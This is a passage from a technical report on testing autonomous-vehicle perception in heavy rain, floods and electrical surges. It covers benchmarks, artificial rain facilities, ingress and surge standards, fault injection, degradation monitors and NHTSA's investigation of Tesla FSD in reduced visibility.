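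The labels may also favor Gemini-3.1-Pro, which did best on the test among the models without special training. Two AI models drafted the labels, and Gemini-3.1-Pro refined them. People checked every question, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The team's own model shows the clearest weather effect. After training on normal weather only, it was correct in 65% of cases in normal weather and 37% in snow. Further training on bad-weather recordings raised its accuracy in snow to 63%. The second stage also used a different training method, so the new data may not explain the whole gain.

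### Severe errors behind a good average

Two detectors can find the same share of pedestrian labels in a test even though only one is likely to cause a collision. Suppose a test video has 30 frames a second and 1,000 pedestrian labels, one for each person in each frame, and both detectors find 95% of them. The first misses 50 different people for one frame each, and tracking software can easily fill those gaps. The second misses one person for 50 frames in a row, or 1.7 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 23 metres.

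Averages over conditions can also hide differences between them. *Robo3D* (2023), a benchmark for lidar models, scores each model's errors relative to those of a reference model, which are set at 100. FIDNet, a segmentation model, scored 76 in fog, where it made fewer errors than the reference, and 123 on wet ground, where it made more. Its average over eight corruptions was 122. The KITTI-C scores above cover only cars, not pedestrians.

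Reports would be more useful if they gave the miss rate at the detection threshold the car uses, with separate figures for pedestrians within stopping distance and for each kind of weather. The longest run of missed frames would also be useful. Measuring such narrow groups takes far more data than most real-world datasets contain.

### Labels for things nobody can see

Heavy rain also hides objects from the annotators who label the test images. Suppose a storm recording contains 100 pedestrians and the annotators can see only 80. A detector finds 64 of those and none of the other 20. Its score is 80%, but it has found only 64% of the pedestrians. If it did find one of the hidden 20, the benchmark would count that detection as a false alarm.

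ACDC includes clear-weather images of the same places, which help annotators label kerbs and buildings in the rain images. They don't help with a pedestrian who crossed in the rain, because that person doesn't appear in them. Lidar can help if its view is clear, but the same rain may have blocked it or added false points.

Artificial weather largely avoids this problem because the labels come from the original clear image, but they remain correct only if the program doesn't change what is in the scene. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) classified 849 failed attempts to add rain to photographs. Most only looked unrealistic, but about 14% had changed the content of the scene, so the original labels might no longer be correct.

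### Missing extremes

None of the benchmarks described here has a category for floodwater or lightning. Their rain categories also combine very different conditions, so a detector's score for "rain" may mostly reflect its performance in drizzle.

Simulated noise, missing data and timing errors are the nearest substitutes for an electrical disturbance. On nuScenes-C, a timing mismatch between the sensors cut RoboFusion's score from 69.9 to 40.9, while simulated rain cut it only to 67.6. A storm that disrupted a camera's clock could therefore reduce this model's performance more than the simulated rain did. Benchmarks of this kind cannot show how often a real surge would cause such an error.

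A flood dataset would need the depth of the water as well as its outline. Someone would have to measure the depth on site during the recording, or survey the road beforehand and check it for damage afterwards.

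## Physical tests with rain, water and electrical pulses

A physical test exposes a real sensor to water or sends an electrical pulse through its wiring, so its results do not depend on how realistic a simulator is. Artificial rain is hard to control. At one facility, moving the test path about half a metre sideways cut the average rain rate along it by more than 40%. Standards define the electrical pulses precisely, but a device can often pass even if its output is briefly wrong.

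### Making and measuring rain

Engineers in the European research project ROADVIEW used garden sprinklers to make rain on an outdoor test track in Germany. According to *Rain Validation*, which describes their checks, one rotating sprinkler delivers 6.88 litres a minute over a half-circle with a radius of 9 metres. This averages about 3 mm/h, since a litre of water on a square metre is a millimetre of rain. Heavier rain needs several overlapping sprinklers.

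The engineers produced rain of 10 mm/h along 112 metres of track, 25 mm/h along 56 metres and 50 mm/h along only 28 metres. Because the heavier rain covered a shorter distance, it would weaken the lidar echo less overall. By the lidar law given earlier, a target at the far end of the rain would return 72% of its dry-weather echo at 10 mm/h, 75% at 25 mm/h and 80% at 50 mm/h.

The engineers measured the rain by collecting water for 30 minutes at each position, weighing it and dividing its volume by the area of the container. They also used a disdrometer, which measures the size and speed of falling drops, and a small weather station that recorded the wind. They then left both instruments outdoors for five days and recorded 370 minutes of natural rain for comparison.

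Steady rain and alternating bursts and pauses can produce the same half-hour total. CEN's *EN 17277:2019* (2019), a European standard for rain gauges, uses one-minute intervals. A minute is still long for a sensor, since the lidar that Sezgin and colleagues tested records 1,200 frames in that time.

The targets stand at measured distances, which ranged from 10 to 112 metres in the recordings behind *REHEARSE-3D* (2025). Engineers record them first in dry air and then in rain, with all the sensors' clocks synchronised. It helps to run the rain test twice, once with a small roof over the sensor and once without. The run with the roof measures the effect of rain in the air, and the difference between the two runs is mostly due to water on the sensor's cover.

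### Why equal rain rates can have unequal effects

Suppose that all the drops in a shower have the same diameter *D* and fall at the same speed *v*. They remove light from a beam at a rate per metre of about

*α* = 3*r* / (*Dv*)

where *r* is the rain rate in metres per second. As with tyre spray, smaller drops block more light per litre of water. Speed matters too, because slower drops stay in the air longer, so more of them are in the beam at any moment.

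Rain that measures 10 mm/h on a gauge can remove very different amounts of light, depending on the size of its drops. Drops 2 millimetres wide, falling at their natural speed of 6.5 metres per second, remove about 0.06% of the light per metre. Drops half a millimetre wide, which naturally fall at 2 metres per second, remove about 0.8%, or 13 times as much. The lidar law, which assumes a natural mixture of sizes, gives 0.15%.

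Spray nozzles can produce drops of the wrong size and speed. High pressure breaks water into a fine spray, and large drops from a low nozzle do not fall far enough to reach the speed they would have in natural rain. A 3-millimetre drop that starts from rest 3 metres above the ground lands at about 6 metres per second instead of 8.

Xia and colleagues measured artificial rain and found that in parts of the test area larger drops fell faster, as they do in natural rain, but elsewhere most drops were small and slow. The areas with the most rain were not those where the drops were most like natural rain, so testers could not use a map of rain rates to choose where to test.

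### Finding the equivalent natural rain

Xia and colleagues propose describing each test path by the natural rain rate it best represents. They tried this in a single-lane facility on its lightest setting, "drizzle". They used a disdrometer to measure the rain at 45 points under a group of three nozzles, in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long.

For each point, they sorted the drops into 32 size classes and 32 speed classes. They compared the result with natural rain at a similar rate, using more than 10,000 one-minute samples collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China. They then gave each point a realism score, which is higher when the two patterns match and lower when the artificial rain contains drops that the natural samples lack.

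The equivalent rate for a path is an average in which realistic points count for more:

*r*ₑ = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the measured rate at point *i* and *w*ᵢ is its realism score. For example, if a path has two points, one at 10 mm/h with a score of 0.6 and the other at 20 mm/h with a score of 0.2, its equivalent rate is 12.5 mm/h, whereas its simple average is 15 mm/h.

The team also calculated an uncertainty for each rate. They started with the standard error of the weighted average, then increased it if the drops were unrealistic, and again if lidar data on a dummy 20 metres away differed from data recorded in natural rain. The natural-rain data came from RainSense, a set of 728 recordings made with the same type of lidar and dummy.

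| Path | Average measured rate (mm/h) | Equivalent rate (mm/h) | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 1.0 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.8 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.6 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.3 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.9 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.3 | 0.46 |

A single setting therefore produced average rain rates from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h. Paths II and III had the most water, but their drops were the least like natural rain. On both paths, the lidar's point count and measured reflectivity were near or below the bottom of the range for natural rain at the same rate. Small, slow drops would have this effect. Path V had the most realistic drops, but the lidar recorded more points on the dummy there than it would in natural rain. Xia and colleagues recommend Paths IV and VI, which do reasonably well on every measure.

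Xia and colleagues argue convincingly against labelling a test with one nominal rate, but their evidence for the proposed replacement is weaker. The recommended paths have realism scores below 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match, and the scores depend on weights the team chose. They also acknowledge that the lidar results cannot confirm the uncertainties, because those results helped to set them.

The ± figures apply to the average rain rate, not to the range of rates along the path. On Path IV, the local rate has a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm/h. The local rates may also be unreliable because they come from a disdrometer, which *Rain Validation* calls unsuitable for measuring the rate of artificial rain. The most important limitation for storms is that the method still lacks a reference for heavy rain, because the natural rain samples stop at 20 mm/h.

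### The Cerema platform and other facilities

Cerema, a French public agency, runs PAVIN, a 30-metre-long indoor fog and rain platform that researchers have used to study human vision, cameras and lidar. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) lists the platform's reference instruments. One measures visibility in fog from 5 to 1,000 metres, and another measures the size of fog droplets. A rain gauge and a drop-measuring instrument take readings once a second and can record rain rates up to 1,200 mm/h.

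Even at facilities with good instruments, the simulated rain rate can differ from the setting. Xia and colleagues cite ROADVIEW measurements at PAVIN, where settings of 17, 50, 101 and 175 mm/h produced about 19, 39, 83 and 139 mm/h. On the German outdoor track, settings of 10 and 25 mm/h produced 8.7 and 17.4 mm/h. When the actual rate is lower than the setting, a laboratory that reports only the setting can make a sensor look more robust than it is.

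The length of the platform also limits these tests. By the lidar law, rain in a 30-metre hall would have to fall at about 164 mm/h to weaken an echo as much as 25 mm/h does over 100 metres. PAVIN's 175 mm/h setting exceeds that rate, but raising the rate to make up for a short hall also puts far more water on the sensor's cover, so the test no longer represents the lighter rain.

Test facilities do not yet use a standard set of rainfall rates. Jtown in Japan offers 30, 50 and 80 mm/h, while the hall that Sezgin and colleagues used offers 16 to 98 mm/h over an area of 50 by 4 metres. That hall needs about 330 litres of water a minute at its highest rate. *The Rain Test Domain* describes an outdoor facility whose operators measure drop size and how evenly the rain falls, as well as its intensity. An ISO working group is preparing a common method for testing sensors in bad weather.

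### Water-ingress ratings

Rain tests measure what a sensor detects, whereas ingress tests check whether water gets into its housing. Ingress results appear as an IP code, such as IP67, in which the first digit covers dust and solid objects and the second covers water. IEC 60529 defines the general code, and ISO 20653 adapts it to road vehicles.

| Second digit | Test |
|---|---|
| 4 | Splashes from all directions |
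| 5 | Jet of 12.5 litres a minute |
| 6 | Jet of 100 litres a minute |
| 7 | Immersion to 1 metre for 30 minutes |
| 9K | Close-range jets at 80 to 100 bar, with water at 80°C |

A higher water-protection digit in an IP code does not always include the protection of the lower ones. A housing rated only for immersion may leak under a jet, because a jet can push aside a seal that still water would press shut. Manufacturers therefore often give two ratings, such as IP67 and IP69K.

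The immersion test doesn't reproduce the sudden cooling of a hot sensor when a vehicle drives into a flood, because it uses water within about 5°C of the device's own temperature. If a sealed sensor at 60°C plunges into water at 15°C, the air inside cools and its pressure falls by about 14%. This adds as much to the pressure difference across the seals as an extra 1.4 metres of depth. ISO 16750-4, a standard for climatic tests on vehicle electronics, has a separate test that suddenly cools hot equipment with ice water.

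Ratings come from tests of new samples in clean water, so they do not show how a seal will perform after years of heat, vibration and road salt. They also do not measure image quality, so a camera can earn the highest rating even if drops on its lens hide pedestrians.

### Pulses on power lines

Cars produce surges even in fine weather. Switching off a motor, for example, causes a negative voltage spike because the current in its coil cannot stop at once. ISO 7637-2 defines test pulses for such events, and ISO 16750-2 covers longer disturbances in the power supply. IEC 61000-4-5 covers surges from lightning and from switching in the electricity grid, which matter for roadside cameras and cars that are charging. The vehicle levels below are for 12-volt systems.

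| Test | Event | Shape | Highest listed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 7637-2, pulse 1 | Disconnecting an inductive load | 2 ms | −150 V |
| ISO 7637-2, pulse 2a | Current stops in a parallel circuit | 0.05 ms | +112 V |
| ISO 7637-2, pulse 3a | Switching | Bursts of spikes, each 0.00015 ms | −220 V |
| ISO 16750-2, load dump | Battery disconnects while the alternator is charging it | 40 to 400 ms | 101 V |
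| IEC 61000-4-5 | Lightning or grid switching | Rises in 0.0012 ms, halves by 0.05 ms | 4,000 V |

Voltage alone is a poor guide to how much harm a pulse can do. A protective diode that limits the voltage to 35 volts would have to absorb about 100 joules in a 400-millisecond load dump with 2 ohms of source resistance. The same diode would absorb less than 1 joule from a 2,000-volt surge between a wire and earth, because the surge is so short.

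Lightning can also produce surges above the highest test level in IEC 61000-4-5. In the earlier example of a roadside camera, a strike 50 metres from its pole created a difference of about 4,800 volts between the camera's two earths.

A test engineer told Interference Technology that the load-dump test needs revision for electric cars because they have no alternator, and that the surge tests for mains equipment are becoming necessary for them. UNECE's *UN R010*, the international regulation on electromagnetic compatibility in vehicles, already includes surge tests for equipment that connects to the grid for charging.

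### Aircraft tests for damage and upset

Aircraft equipment undergoes a more detailed lightning test, Section 22 of DO-160, a standard from the US organisation RTCA. The summary *RTCA DO-160 Section 22* describes two groups of tests. In pin injection, engineers apply pulses directly to the connector pins to see whether the equipment survives. In cable-bundle tests, they induce pulses in the connected cables to see whether the equipment malfunctions (known as "upset"). The specification for each piece of equipment defines what counts as a pass.

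*Fundamentals of DO-160F, Section 22*, from In Compliance Magazine, explains the pulses in an older revision of the standard. Waveform 4, for example, peaks at 6.4 microseconds and falls to half its peak at 69 microseconds. Waveform 3 oscillates at 1 or 10 MHz, as a cable does after a sudden disturbance. The test levels run from 1, for well-protected equipment, to 5, for severe surroundings. For waveform 3, Smiths Interconnect's *Diode selection guide* lists 100 volts and 4 amperes at level 1 and 3,200 volts and 128 amperes at level 5.

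Engineers also repeat the pulses, because lightning can produce several in quick succession. A multiple-stroke test applies one large pulse and up to 14 smaller ones, and a multiple-burst test applies groups of about 20 short pulses. Repeated pulses are also useful for testing perception, because a second pulse can arrive while the software is still recovering from the first.

The FAA's *AC 20-136B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, describes how the aircraft maker determines what level the equipment must withstand by working out where lightning can strike and what surge it would cause in each system's wiring. In May 2026, the FAA replaced this version with *Aircraft Electrical and Electronic System Lightning Protection* (2026), which presents its method as one way to comply, not the only one.

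Even these tests may not match conditions in flight. West (2011) argues in *Assessment of and Recommendations for RTCA/DO-160F Section 22 Lightning Induced Transient Susceptibility* that one waveform for composite aircraft is too slow. It came from ground tests in which a nearby return conductor, absent in flight, slowed the current. West adds that almost no aircraft naturally resonates near 1 MHz, one of the two test frequencies. The argument rests largely on circuit models and concerns an older revision of the standard, but it is a good reason not to assume that a standard pulse accurately reproduces the effects of lightning.

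### Recording the frames after a pulse

If a pulse freezes or drops a camera's pictures for several frames without damaging the camera, the pass criterion determines whether the camera has failed the test. ISO 16750 grades results from A, where every function works throughout, to E, where the device needs repair. Class C allows a function to stop during the test if it recovers by itself afterwards.

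One test in ISO 16750-2 drops a 12-volt supply to 4.5 volts for a tenth of a second, and the customer and supplier may agree to let the device reset. A camera could therefore pass even if it took ten seconds to restart.

A better test would judge the hardware and the perception output separately. It could work as follows:

1. Point the camera at a moving pedestrian dummy and a panel of lamps that displays a rapidly changing number. The number shows when the camera really captured each picture.
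2. Film the scene with a second camera that runs on a battery and sends its data through optical fibre, so that the pulse cannot easily reach both cameras.
3. Run the car's own perception software and record several minutes without pulses as a baseline.
4. Apply a pulse at a random moment. Record the supply voltage, every picture with its timestamp, every detection and every error message.
5. Keep recording for a minute without restarting anything. Then inspect the hardware, run reference images through the network, and reload the software before the next pulse.

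The table shows an invented result for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second.

| Time after pulse | Hardware record | Pictures | Detector output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 s | Brief voltage dip, no error message | 3 missing | None |
| 0.1 to 0.4 s | Normal | 9 copies of an old picture | Dummy in its old position |
| After 0.4 s | Normal | Live | Correct |

The hardware passes this trial because nothing broke and the camera recovered by itself. The perception record shows 12 consecutive missing or outdated frames, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 5.6 metres. The software received no warning for the last nine frames.

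A surge test also needs enough pulses to catch a brief vulnerability. IEC 61000-4-5 typically calls for five positive and five negative pulses for each connection. If a camera is vulnerable for only 1 millisecond of each 33-millisecond frame, ten pulses at random moments have about a 26% chance of hitting that millisecond at least once. About 100 pulses would raise the chance to 95% and take less than two hours at one pulse a minute.

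For a lidar or radar, testers can use a moving reflector instead of the lamps. They could also repeat the electrical pulses while water runs over the sensor, since a thunderstorm brings both at once and the standard tests apply them separately.

### Injecting faults into recordings

Testing every possible fault on real hardware would be slow and would destroy many sensors. Possenti and colleagues instead offer free software that adds faults to recorded data. It follows their classification of sensor faults by cause:

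| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Electrical overload in a camera |
| Environmental | Rain, or dirt on a sensor's cover |
| Calibration | A sensor that has shifted on its mounting |
| Software | Late, missing or repeated frames |
| Synergistic | A cracked lens that lets in moisture |

The toolkit has 94 routines, of which 41 are for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Faults that vary in strength have four severity levels. The user chooses when a fault starts and how many frames it lasts. The toolkit labels every frame with the fault, its severity and the affected part of the sensor, which lets developers measure how quickly a fault detector responds.

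Several routines simulate faults that a power surge might cause. A camera with a "silent failure" repeats its last good image, while a lidar with the same fault returns no points. Another routine delivers data up to eight frames late. In the sample recordings, that is a delay of up to 0.8 seconds for the camera and lidar, and up to 2 seconds for the slower radar. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in 2 seconds.

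Injection can supply a number that the pulse test lacks. If *k* stands for a type of disturbance, such as a freeze of a certain length, the chance that a pulse makes the system miss a pedestrian is

P(miss) = Σ P(*k*) × P(miss | *k*)

The pulse test estimates P(*k*), and injection estimates P(miss | *k*). Suppose 10% of pulses freeze the picture for 0.1 seconds, and 1% of those freezes cause a miss. Another 2% of pulses freeze it for 0.8 seconds, and 30% of those freezes cause a miss. In total, 0.7% of pulses cause a miss, and the rarer, longer freezes account for six-sevenths of those misses.

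The toolkit cannot estimate P(*k*), because its faults are synthetic and its users decide how often they occur. Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors or real storms, so "severe" rain in the toolkit does not correspond to a measured rainfall rate. The toolkit also treats the camera, lidar and radar data separately, so to imitate a surge that hits all three, a user has to schedule the faults for the same moment.

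### Three safety standards

ISO 26262 covers failures caused by malfunctioning parts, such as a frozen camera. Developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether people could avoid the harm, and the rating determines how strict the requirements are. At the strictest level, random hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. That calculation does not suit common-cause failures, such as those from a power surge, and the standard requires a separate analysis of them.

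ISO 21448 applies when the camera works properly but the detector misses a pedestrian because of rain in the image. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as heavy rain, that expose a limit of the design. They test the scenarios they know to be dangerous, search for others, and improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. A cracked lens that fogs up in the rain needs analysis under both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and separate teams working on each standard could overlook it.

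ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI. Under it, developers set safety requirements for the trained model, check whether the data cover the conditions of use, use evidence to argue that the model is safe enough, and monitor it after release. The guidance applies directly to a detector trained on little heavy rain, but it sets no minimum detection rate for pedestrians in a storm.

Two further standards connect these analyses to tests. ISO 34503 provides a format for describing the operational design domain (ODD), including rain, and ISO 34502 provides a method for choosing and evaluating scenarios within it. The tests support a claimed ODD only if the actual rain intensity matches the nominal setting. The German track's 50 mm/h setting produces only about 31 mm/h, so a developer who claims an ODD of up to 50 mm/h and tests at that setting has evidence only up to about 31 mm/h.

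### What a pass leaves unproved

Regulators are still adapting the electrical rules to driverless cars. UN Regulation No. 10 covers functions related to direct control of the vehicle and the protection of road users, according to *Automotive Type Approval for Electromagnetic Compatibility* from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency. In a driverless car, those functions would seem to include perception. But GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 10* lists a March 2026 proposal to amend the regulation so that it can apply to vehicles with an automated driving system. Until regulators settle how to judge such vehicles, a type approval is weak evidence that the perception output stayed correct during a pulse.

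Sensors can also pass separate rain, water and electrical pulse tests but fail in a storm that combines these conditions. Water may already have degraded the camera's images when a surge interrupts the lidar, or an old seal may let water into electronics that survived the pulse when dry. Laboratories usually test a few new samples, while a fleet has thousands of sensors of different ages.

None of the ingress or electrical tests evaluates a vehicle's driving decisions. The Waymo that entered Salado Creek had detected the floodwater, and a better seal or surge protector would not have stopped it from driving in.

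## Detecting that perception has degraded

A car can respond to poor perception only if its software detects the problem, which engineers call degradation detection. This involves three questions: whether a sensor is impaired, whether the input is unlike the training data, and whether a particular output is wrong. The answers often differ. The detector may still find every pedestrian in pictures taken through a wet lens. A working camera may record a flood unlike anything in the training data, and a detector can miss someone in a familiar street on a dry day.

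The main public evidence on how well cars on the road detect degraded perception comes from a US investigation of 3.2 million Teslas, which concerns glare, fog and dust more than rain.

### Measuring a sensor's health

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, describes a network that estimates from a single picture how badly each of 12 problems affects a camera. They include rain, fog, motion blur and an obstructed lens. Each problem gets a severity *s* between 0 and 1, and a formula combines the severities into one health score:

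*H* = (1 − *s*₁)^*k*₁ × (1 − *s*₂)^*k*₂ × … × (1 − *s*₁₂)^*k*₁₂

The exponent *k* is larger for problems that Aher considers more dangerous. It is 1.10 for rain and 1.84 for an obstructed lens. A score of 0.9 or more counts as healthy and a score below 0.6 as critical. Rain with a severity of 0.3 gives a score of 0.7^1.10, or 0.68, which is degraded but not critical. A lens obstruction of the same severity gives 0.52, and the two together give 0.35.

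Multiplying keeps eleven good values from hiding one serious problem. With a simple average, a camera with a completely blocked lens would score 11/12, or 0.92, and count as healthy. But multiplying also lets small errors accumulate. If the network wrongly assigned a severity of 0.05 to all 12 problems in a perfect picture, the score would fall to 0.54.

On artificially degraded street scenes, the score was off by 0.064 on average, a large error when the healthy range is only 0.1 wide. But it fell before the detector YOLOv8 failed, with an average lead of 0.47 on the severity scale. The warning time depends on how quickly conditions worsen. If fog thickened steadily from zero to maximum severity over ten seconds, the lead would be 4.7 seconds, but if spray from a lorry covered the lens in half a second, it would be about a quarter of a second.

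This method would miss a camera that has frozen on an old image of a clear street, because the image looks normal. According to Possenti and colleagues, most diagnostic models also learn from datasets with few hardware faults, so they may recognise rain much better than the after-effects of a power surge.

Lidar needs a different check. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026), a study of lidar in dust, smoke and similar conditions, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then rebuilds them. The network learns only from sequences recorded in normal operation, so it rebuilds abnormal ones less accurately, and a growing reconstruction error indicates that the lidar is degrading. Engineers need no labelled examples of failure, which are scarce. But an unfamiliar, harmless place might also raise the error, so an alarm does not prove that the lidar is degrading.

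### Waymo's cars as weather stations

Waymo's cars estimate the weather with the sensors they already use for driving. Waymo said in 2022 that it uses the presence or absence of raindrops on the sensor windows to classify conditions. It also borrows a method from meteorologists, who have long used lasers to measure fog, dust and rain. Waymo combined its sensor data with readings from dedicated visibility instruments to produce a numerical estimate of visibility.

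Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which a dark object keeps only 5% of its contrast. If *α* is the extinction coefficient from the lidar equation, that distance is

*V* = ln(20) / *α* ≈ 3 / *α*

If the lidar law roughly holds for visible light, visibility is about 1.1 kilometres in rain of 25 mm/h and 470 metres in rain of 100 mm/h. Both are far more than a car needs to stop. Drops on the lens could still ruin the picture at these visibilities, so the car has to monitor its sensor windows as well as measure visibility.

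Waymo also combines estimates from its whole fleet into a map, which it has used to track fog moving into San Francisco from the Pacific. Ordinary weather stations are too sparse for this. Many are at airports, and one near San Francisco is on a mountain at 3,553 feet (1,083 metres), above most of the area's clouds. According to Waymo, its cars can detect drizzle that local weather radar misses.

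The map is useful for safety mainly because one car's measurements can reveal fog before another car enters it. A system could also use a weather estimate to switch between weather-specific detection thresholds like those of Taylor and colleagues. But Waymo has not said how often its estimates are wrong, and a rain measurement does not show how deep the water on a road is.

### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

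To judge whether a picture is unlike the training data, software can first reduce it to a list of numbers called features, then measure how far they lie from the features of the training pictures. Suppose there are only two features, brightness and sharpness. Let *a* and *b* be their distances from the training average, in standard deviations, and *ρ* the correlation between them. A common score, the Mahalanobis distance *D*, is

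*D*² = (*a*² − 2*ρab* + *b*²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

If bright training pictures are usually sharp, *ρ* might be 0.8. A sunny picture two standard deviations above average in both brightness and sharpness then has a distance of 2.1. A picture of daytime fog that is just as bright, but two standard deviations less sharp than average, has a distance of 6.3 because that combination is rare, even though neither value is extreme on its own.

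Real systems use hundreds of features, and their training pictures may form several clusters, such as city streets and motorways. A Gaussian mixture model fits a separate bell-shaped distribution to each cluster and flags a picture that is improbable under all of them. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) tests this method in artificial fog of three densities. The visibility figures below come from the formula above.

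| Visibility | Normal pictures flagged, if the threshold catches 95% of foggy ones | Chance that a foggy picture scores higher than a normal one |
|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 92.3% | 60.5% |
| 300 m | 84.6% | 70.3% |
| 150 m | 47.8% | 88.2% |

Random guessing would give 50% in the last column, so the method barely recognises thin fog. Even in the thickest fog, it has to flag almost half of the normal pictures to catch nearly every foggy one.

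Failing to detect thin fog may do little harm. The detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested did about as well in real fog as on clear days, so a perfect fog alarm would often have gone off when detection was fine. An unfamiliarity score would also miss the washed-out creek crossing, because the water there looks ordinary. A high score is a reason for caution, but it cannot replace checking the output itself.

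There are fewer results for real weather. Aher reports that the camera-health network also worked, without further training, on real photographs of fog, rain and snow from DAWN. But the severity of the weather in such photographs is rarely measured, so researchers can use them to check that a score falls in bad weather, but not whether it falls by the right amount. There is no established detection rate for real rain of 50 mm/h, for example.

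### Checking one sensor against another

A missed pedestrian has no confidence score to check, but a second sensor may reveal the miss. To compare two distance measurements *d*₁ and *d*₂ with typical errors *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, software can calculate

*q* = |*d*₁ − *d*₂| / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

Suppose the lidar places a car 40 metres ahead, with a typical error of 0.1 metres, and the radar places it at 41.5 metres, with a typical error of 0.5 metres. Then *q*, the gap divided by the combined typical error, is 2.9. If both sensors work normally, random error produces a gap that large only about 0.3% of the time. At ten independent comparisons a second, though, an alarm threshold of 2.9 would still produce a false alarm about every 30 seconds.

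A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong. If the radar picks up an echo where the camera shows an empty road, the echo may come from a pedestrian the camera has missed or from a metal drain cover. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but in heavy rain the camera and lidar may both miss a pedestrian and outvote the radar that detected them.

The comparison also fails when both sensors make the same mistake. In the earlier storm example, the lidar also misses 40% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, so those pedestrians produce no disagreement. Running two different networks on the same camera image is cheaper than adding a sensor, but both networks are even more likely to report an empty road if the pedestrian isn't visible in the image.

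### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if degradation is rare. Suppose perception is degraded for one second in every 1,000, and a monitor that checks the camera once a second flags 95% of the degraded seconds and 1% of the others. About 91% of its alarms would be false.

In 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours of driving, the monitor flags 95 of the 100 degraded seconds. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 normal ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or 9%, are correct. In general,

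P(degraded | alarm) = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *h* is the share of degraded seconds it flags, *f* the share of normal seconds it flags, and *p* the share of all seconds that are degraded. In a storm that degrades perception 30% of the time, 98% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. This is another use for forecasts and fleet weather maps, because a system can take alarms more seriously when it already has reason to expect bad weather.

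Requiring three alarms in a row would remove almost all false alarms if they were independent, but they usually are not, since a low sun can cause them for many seconds. The rule also delays a correct warning by at least two seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres.

By the threshold rule given earlier for detection boxes, a 9% chance of a real problem justifies a response if missing the problem is at least 10.5 times as bad as reacting to a false alarm. That ratio is easy to accept when the response is a slightly longer following distance, but much harder when it is sudden braking on a motorway.

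Drivers may also learn to ignore real warnings if false ones are frequent. Regulators have looked into unnecessary braking too, though NHTSA closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That decision does not show that braking for every weather alarm would be safe.

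### The investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so a person must supervise it and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and it developed software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

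On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Sriram and Shepardson reported for Reuters that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one.

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed other crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

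The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under NHTSA's crash-reporting order seven months later, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the day after filing that report. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them. It would apparently not have changed the other six.

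When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about the updated system as well as the original, and it is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a failure rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes some may be missing from the count. A rate would also require the distance FSD drove in glare, fog and dust, which is not public.

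### Rain, alerts and the July request

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, which defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear", such as airborne obscurants or light sources that prevent the system from classifying what is ahead. According to a footnote, wipers and headlights may clear general rain and darkness.

The request therefore leaves ordinary rain largely outside the investigation, although wipers clear only the glass and not the rain in the air beyond it. Rain too heavy for the wipers might still fit the definition, but the crash conditions NHTSA names are glare, fog and dust. The case is only indirect evidence about storms. It raises doubts about whether Tesla's software detects that its cameras have degraded, but does not show how often the software fails in rain.

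NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise a low-visibility condition after it comes into view, how soon the driver gets an alert, and how long after the alert the system disengages. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise.

Tesla must also describe any changes since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and say whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards. The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is looking away may miss a real warning.

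According to NHTSA, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities or that they needed to intervene. The agency asks Tesla whether several public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this claim has little reason to watch for signs that the system's perception has degraded.

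### The photon-counting claim

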